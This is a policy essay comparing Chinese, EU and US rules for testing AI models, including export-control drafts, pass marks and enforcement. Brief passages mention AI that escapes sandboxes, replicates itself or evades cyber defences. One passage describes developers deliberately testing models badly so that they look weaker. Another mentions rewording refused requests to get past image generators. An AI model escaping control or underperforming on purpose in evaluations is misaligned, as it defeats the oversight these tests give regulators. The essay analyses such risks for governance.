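All of these tests would use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The refusal test would come last, to check the safeguards of any hosted model that crossed a threshold. It would need far more questions than the Chinese standard requires for each risk. A model that correctly refuses 20 out of 20 weapons questions could still have a true failure rate as high as almost 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it correctly refuses 300 out of 300, that upper limit falls to about 1 percent.

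Most companies that file would never need the full assessment, so the rule needs a way to pick out the most capable models. Draft export controls on frontier models, including their weights, show how hard this is. Two other ministries, those of commerce and of science and technology, proposed the controls on 16 October 2026. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three alternative criteria: at least 10²⁶ operations of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on some measure of performance or use.

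No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the compute threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a Chinese filing rule with California's threshold would not have required tests of any released model, while the EU's threshold would have covered the largest ones. Four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters, but as ChinaTalk points out, a developer could design a model to stay just below that number. The quick screening would help because regulators could apply it to any model near either threshold.

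The same draft comes closer than the filing system to requiring an assessment of dangerous capabilities. Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that it would ban the export of AI with high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes and replicating itself. Someone would have to measure those rates before the ban could apply to a given model.

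The draft, however, is meant to stop such technology from leaving China, and a company could apparently still sell it at home. For less sensitive frontier models, publishing the weights would require only an "automatic licence", which the commerce ministry suggests would be granted almost immediately. Colville thinks the priority is to monitor releases, but he notes that the ministries could later use the licences to delay or block them. That would let China hold back open weights, which the filing system cannot do. A rule aimed at catastrophe would have to combine the filing system with the export licences, so that the same test results governed whether a company could offer a chatbot in China and whether it could release the weights abroad.

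### Whether the institutions could manage it

The CAC may be poorly suited to overseeing tests for dangerous capabilities, because it is an internet regulator with long experience of controlling information and no evident expertise in virology. But its remit has been widening. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260 wrote under the CAC's guidance, warns in its preface of automated cyberattacks and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control. The CAC is also responsible for the coming standard on agents. It issued the Interim Measures jointly with several ministries, so it could bring in their specialists without a new kind of regulation.

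Regulators might not need a new rule to start turning content tests towards dangerous capabilities. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, says in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a yardstick for judging companies. Local cyberspace offices already ask applicants for more than the published standard requires. They could likewise ask the largest developers for capability results, although developers could resist a request more easily than a legal duty.

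Other ministries may not want the CAC to take charge. Chen reports that the industry ministry's research centre is building its own benchmark because it thinks current frameworks don't meet the needs of complex safety governance. The commerce and science ministries have their export draft. When the AI agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies in early 2026, the national computer emergency response centre and the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued separate warnings. A developer could face several tests with different definitions of danger, and each agency could assume that another was handling biology.

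Yet these bodies also work together. The industry ministry's research centre helped draft the Basic Requirements, and the ministry joined the CAC in issuing the May 2026 policy on agents. One solution would be a shared testing centre whose results all the ministries accept. The China AI Safety and Development Association, set up as a counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, might coordinate it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the association has given more influence to experts who appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks.

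Incentives are a harder problem. Companies already train their models to pass the content test, and this gives the public roughly the behaviour the regulator wanted. In a capability test, a company wants its model to look weak, and the easiest way to do that is to test it badly. A tester who gives up after one attempt, or withholds a useful tool, will get a reassuring result without lying. The export draft would make this worse, because a company could lose its foreign market if its model scored high for hacking.

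Regulators could set a minimum level of effort for the tests and repeat a sample of them themselves. They could also compare the results with what the company tells its customers. If a model wins programming contests but fails beginners' hacking exercises, regulators should ask why. Independent observers inside the company would also help, but The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Anthropic has proposed them and China has not.

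Some secrecy is unavoidable, since nobody should publish the biology questions or the model's best answers. But the CAC doesn't publish failed filings even now, and outsiders would have no way to tell a rigorous capability test from a formality. Publishing a short summary for each model, giving the dangers tested, the amount of effort and whether the model crossed a threshold, would solve this problem. Even with these summaries, the Chinese state would still learn from the results which models are best at breaking into computers, which its security services might find useful. The same concern applies to government testing in any country with an intelligence service.

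The remaining objection is that capability tests could make censorship respectable. TC260, the committee that would probably write the tests, also wrote the standard for training data with all sensitive political content removed (China Media Project, *Responding to AI Risks*, 2024). A commentary in South Korea's OhmyNews (2026) finds that the new framework covers the catastrophic risks that worry Americans alongside illegal information that threatens the state's ideological security. If one certificate covered both, the government could block a chatbot for discussing Tiananmen and announce that the chatbot had failed a safety test. The work of foreign scientists who had helped design the biology questions would then lend credibility to that decision.

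Keeping the capability tests separate from the political ones, with different questions, different testers and separately published results, is a better protection than refusing to help. Refusal would not remove the censorship, which was in place years before anyone proposed adding capability tests. If the tests were separate, a foreign laboratory could share a method for measuring what a model knows about pathogens without contributing to the political test, and the published results would show which test a blocked model had failed.

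## Does China regulate AI more tightly than the West?

China has had "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations" for the past four years, according to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). Sheehan adds that China largely caught up with the United States in AI technology over the same period.

Sheehan counts more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations in China. The early ones protected the censorship system. In the past two years the government has added rules on labelling AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and jobs lost to AI. Sheehan considers China's vetting of training data and models far more burdensome than anything in President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which set up voluntary testing.

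Sheehan is right about some kinds of strictness and wrong about others. He is also roughly right that Chinese companies did well under the rules, but their success is weak evidence of how the rules affected them.

### The argument Sheehan is answering

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that new rules would let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he cancelled the first version of his order in May because he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put that lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

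American AI companies have also invoked competition with China while racing ahead, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have since backed some form of slowdown. Dario Amodei of Anthropic now accepts that democracies should slow down, but by no more than their lead over China, because he thinks Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them.

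In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, but she infers from current policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, no lead would be large enough to permit regulation.

A similar argument exists in China. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks that American developers were debating. He suggested that Chinese companies might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks", according to Catherine Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

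Some American politicians have cited China as a reason to regulate. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" and warned against letting a rival write the rules. Sheehan complained in his 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that foreigners either dismissed China's AI rules as meaningless or used them as a political prop. His 2026 article also uses the rules to argue about American policy, so it deserves the same scrutiny.

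### The regimes side by side

The table compares the regimes on the six questions posed at the start. The EU column includes duties that apply only to companies that signed the Code of Practice.

| Question | China | EU | California, New York and Illinois | US federal programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the test look for? | 31 content risks | Systemic risk, including four named dangers | Catastrophic risk, with tests of the developer's choosing | Mainly cyber capability |
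| Whom does the rule cover? | Public services able to influence opinion | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Developers that volunteer |
| Who does the testing? | The provider, then officials | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | The developer; an auditor checks compliance in Illinois from 2028 | The government |
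| When does it happen? | Before launch and after important updates | During training, before release and afterwards | By the time of release, and during internal use | Up to 30 days before release |
| What counts as passing? | 90 percent acceptable answers, plus two limits on refusals | Risks that the developer can justify as acceptable | Keeping to the developer's own framework | No pass mark |
| What follows from failure? | No launch, or suspension of a running service | Orders to reduce risk, restriction, recall, or a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | Nothing automatic |

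The regimes can't be ranked by what they make developers test for, because a test for subversive content is neither stricter nor laxer than a test for help with pathogens. They can be ranked on the other questions, but no regime is the tightest on all of them.

China's test covers far more companies. More than 800 services have completed the filing, while the EU Code's drafters expected its safety duties to apply to 5 to 15 companies. A start-up with a modest chatbot needs official approval in China but would not have to test for systemic or catastrophic risk in Europe or California.

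The EU's AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, which could rival China's rules in breadth. However, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Sheehan's description of China's rules as the "most extensive" is therefore more accurate for rules in force today than for all rules passed so far.

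Only China makes a developer wait for official permission before releasing a model. In the EU and the three US states, a developer can release its model without an official's approval once it has done the required assessment and paperwork.

Chinese officials test a chatbot with their own questions before launch, which Western authorities don't routinely do under these laws. The EU's Code is stricter in other ways, because it calls for evaluators from outside the company and starts to apply during training, when a Chinese laboratory has no duty to test the model.

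China is the only one of the three to set numerical pass marks. This makes its test harder to pass by argument but easier to prepare for. A Chinese provider can run the questions itself and see whether it has reached 90 percent, although local officials may then ask for more. A developer in the EU can't be sure in advance that the AI Office will accept its reasoning.

Nobody seems to have published a careful comparison of compliance costs in China and the West, and the burden depends on the company. A Chinese provider that does the minimum, and has people check everything the standard doesn't leave to software, would need to review 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and another 600 answers in the refusal tests. At one minute each, that would take about 93 hours, a negligible cost for ByteDance. Cleaning the data, retraining a model that fails and waiting for the regulator probably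 cost much more.

The EU's Code could easily be more burdensome than China's rules for developers of the most powerful models, since one study of whether a model helps beginners in a laboratory can take months. China's rules are the heavier burden for almost all other developers, because the Western laws on catastrophic risk impose no requirements on them.

**Penalties.** The EU can impose the largest fines. It could fine a company with $2 billion in revenue 3 percent, or $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California. In China, a suspension can cost more than a fine. A chatbot that earned $500 million a year would lose about $42 million in revenue from a month offline.

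China has done the most enforcement so far. In 2026 the CAC ran a campaign against thousands of AI products. Mills also reports sanctions against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking the rules on labels. Both belong to ByteDance, so the CAC does act against large companies, at least over labels. By late November 2026, the European Commission had only asked developers questions.

China is the least strict of the three on catastrophic capabilities. The EU's Code and the US state laws make the largest developers account for dangerous capabilities, but China's filing does not.

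It is therefore fair to call China's requirements for an ordinary chatbot company "most burdensome," but wrong to say the same of its requirements for a laboratory whose model might be dangerous.

### The June 2026 order beside China's rules

*Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the order from ten experts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. One of them, Matt Petit, finds the order similar on the surface to China's approach, because both governments want to look at powerful models early and then spread approved ones through the economy.

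The largest difference he points to is that the CAC requires an evaluation before launch, which includes political alignment, while the order forbids federal agencies from making code audits, licences or permits a condition of release. Kit Conklin, another of the experts, thinks avoiding licensing is right because it lets the United States study the risks without "ceding the innovation race to Beijing".

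Petit also believes that China's system makes hostile cyberattacks on its models much less likely. CAISI's hijacking tests of DeepSeek's R1-0528 suggest otherwise, even though DeepSeek's chatbot is subject to the Chinese rules.

Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who directs the council's technology programmes, criticises the American arrangement because a developer in a hurry can skip it and because the government will classify the benchmarks, so companies can't fully know what officials expect. In China, providers can't skip the filing and can read the pass marks, but the tests don't cover hacking ability, as the American ones do.

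### Strict on information, gentle on industry

Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang disputes the view that China regulates AI tightly. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, written at the University of Hong Kong in 2024, she argues that laws such as the Interim Measures offer "little protective value" to the Chinese public. She sees them mainly as a signal to companies and local governments that Beijing wants AI to grow.

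She doesn't deny that censorship is strict, and she calls China the first and only country to require something like a licence for launching these services. In a summary for the University of Cologne, she describes the approach as "strict information control juxtaposed with industry-friendly regulation". The Party wants stability, but it also wants growth and national prestige. A chatbot that criticises the Party threatens stability immediately, while harms such as discrimination or lost privacy have not yet caused serious unrest.

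Zhang adds that the Chinese state has a stake in the AI firms it regulates because it invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products. China's economy was also weak in 2023, after a crackdown on technology companies had frightened investors, and American limits on chip exports gave Beijing another reason not to burden its companies further.

The best evidence for her reading is how the Interim Measures changed between the draft of April 2023 and the final text of July. Besides softening the demand for "true and accurate" data and output and exempting services that are not open to the public, the government made several other changes, according to Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*:

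- The draft gave a provider three months to retrain a model after learning that it produced banned content. The final text dropped the deadline and accepted other methods, such as filters.
- A duty to prevent fake information became a duty to increase transparency and reduce harmful fake information.

- A new article promoted shared computing resources and better access to public data.

The government gave way on requirements that were technically impossible or expensive to meet, but it kept the list of forbidden political content, which mattered most to the Party. Two weeks after the rules took effect, the CAC cleared eight companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, to launch their chatbots, as Zhang noted in a 2023 commentary for the Taipei Times.

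In the same commentary she compared this with the legal pressure on Western companies. Italy's authorities had temporarily halted OpenAI's operations over data protection, and American developers were fighting lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation. She expected Chinese courts and regulators to be lenient on these issues. The pressure on Western companies comes from general laws that predate chatbots, so a comparison of AI laws alone would miss it.

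Some of her argument is now out of date. The Basic Requirements of 2025 set numerical standards for duties that the Interim Measures had left vague. Chinese courts have since held AI companies responsible for copyright infringement and for using a person's likeness. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that makers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, according to Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America.

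Sacks argues that some Chinese rules now go further than Western ones. Her example is a new regulation on companion chatbots, which aims to keep users from harming themselves. When she visited China in the summer of 2026, many companies told her they were worried about complying. They would have little reason to worry if the law existed only to send a friendly signal.

Zhang's reading fits catastrophic capability better. She warned in 2024 that leniency could let dangers build up and that officials might notice them too late. Since then, China's binding rules have become stricter on content labelling, AI companions and personal rights, but not on dangerous capabilities.

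### Did the rules slow Chinese companies down?

Sheehan reports that in the early days some companies waited several months for a decision from Chinese regulators. Others read the requirements, gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses that the rules did not cover. Regulators then gained experience from years of meetings with developers, and Sheehan thinks this has made enforcement more reasonable.

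Still, Sacks found that some companies had removed their AI agents from app stores rather than risk breaking the new regulation on AI companions.

Comparisons between countries miss these losses because they cover only each country's best models. Alibaba and ByteDance had the money to wait and to hire compliance staff. A small company that abandoned its chatbot in 2023 doesn't appear in any ranking of models, and nobody knows what it would have built.

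### How far China has caught up

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025.

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, though comparing open and closed models isn't quite the same as comparing countries. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150), released eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (about 153.5), released five months earlier.

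After Kimi K3 appeared in July, some observers concluded that Chinese AI was now level with American AI. The model beat the newest American models in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up at the frontier, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

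For many customers, Chinese models performed close enough to American ones. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked fully. Kimi K3 built its site for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99, according to El Financiero. But British and American testers found Kimi K3 far behind the best US models at cyberattacks, so a model can match its rivals on everyday work and still be far behind them in a dangerous skill.

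By autumn the gap between Chinese and American models looked wider again. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months. Ahmed cites an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by the same amount. He also reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, gave 65 points to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 to China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

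A lag of six or seven months is about the average since 2023, so "kept pace from half a year behind" would be more accurate than "largely caught up", which is generous. Sheehan wrote before Kimi K3 came out, and even then he noted that American companies had regained some of their advantage during the previous year.

### What else could explain the record

Sheehan says the effect of any policy "pales in comparison" with that of capital, talent and computing power, and he doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers to build at scale.

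The United States has other large advantages. It has roughly 16 times China's computing power for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026), which cites Stanford University's annual AI Index. Qian writes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. With differences this large, nobody can infer the effect of a filing rule from the gap between the two countries' best models.

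Chinese developers also benefit from following American ones. They can train on the output of American models, a practice called distillation, and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help, about twice the actual gap. Ahmed attributes the gap's recent widening to tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation, and doesn't mention Chinese regulation as a cause.

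Chinese companies had to satisfy the censors, but the rules may also have helped them by keeping out foreign rivals such as OpenAI. In early 2023, according to Zhang's paper, the authorities stopped Tencent and Ant Group from offering ChatGPT on their platforms. That summer, just before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.

The content test also does not cover research or the release of model weights. No Chinese official had to approve DeepSeek's releases of early 2025 before foreign developers could download them. The rule slows the launch of a public chatbot much more than the development of a better model.

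The record supports the modest conclusion that a country can impose a compulsory test before launch and still have companies that compete near the frontier. This refutes the claim that any regulation means losing to China. It doesn't show that the rules were harmless, because nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done without them.

China's experience is also weaker evidence about American policy than Sheehan suggests. China was behind when it regulated and could make up lost months by copying the leader, whereas the United States would be regulating as the leader and would have no one to copy.

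ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that if American companies held new models back for six months of safety testing, the US lead over China might hardly change, because Chinese developers would have to wait about as long to learn from those models. Limits on computing power or on automated research would reduce the lead, though probably not eliminate it. These are one analyst's estimates about a policy that nobody has tried. Testing before release is the closest Western equivalent of what China already requires, so China's experience is more relevant to that kind of rule than to limits on training.

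### Western rules on what AI may say

Western governments regulate AI content too. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma these models must avoid.

A developer that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to test its model's political answers. Neutrality is about as hard to measure as the "true and accurate" output that China demanded in 2023 and then dropped. If officials decide which answers count as neutral, a company might adjust the model it sells to everyone, because maintaining a separate government version costs money.

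Still, the order is much narrower than China's rules. It covers only what the government buys, so a company that fails to meet its requirements can lose the government as a customer but can still offer the same chatbot to the public without anyone's approval, even if it criticises the president. Chinese providers can't launch a chatbot that freely criticises the Party.

The EU's new content rule binds the whole market. From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI-generated intimate imagery of people who haven't consented, along with child sexual abuse material. To be confident of complying, the maker of an image generator will have to test whether users can get it to produce such images, including by rewording a refused request. The company will need this content test even if its model is far too weak to pose a systemic risk.

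The ban covers a specific harm to identifiable people and does not cover political opinion. China's 31 risks include similar harms, such as pornography and the misuse of someone's likeness, but the same test also covers subversion and damage to the country's image. A European company could use much of the Chinese method, including its question banks and random samples, to test for harms to individuals without testing for political content.
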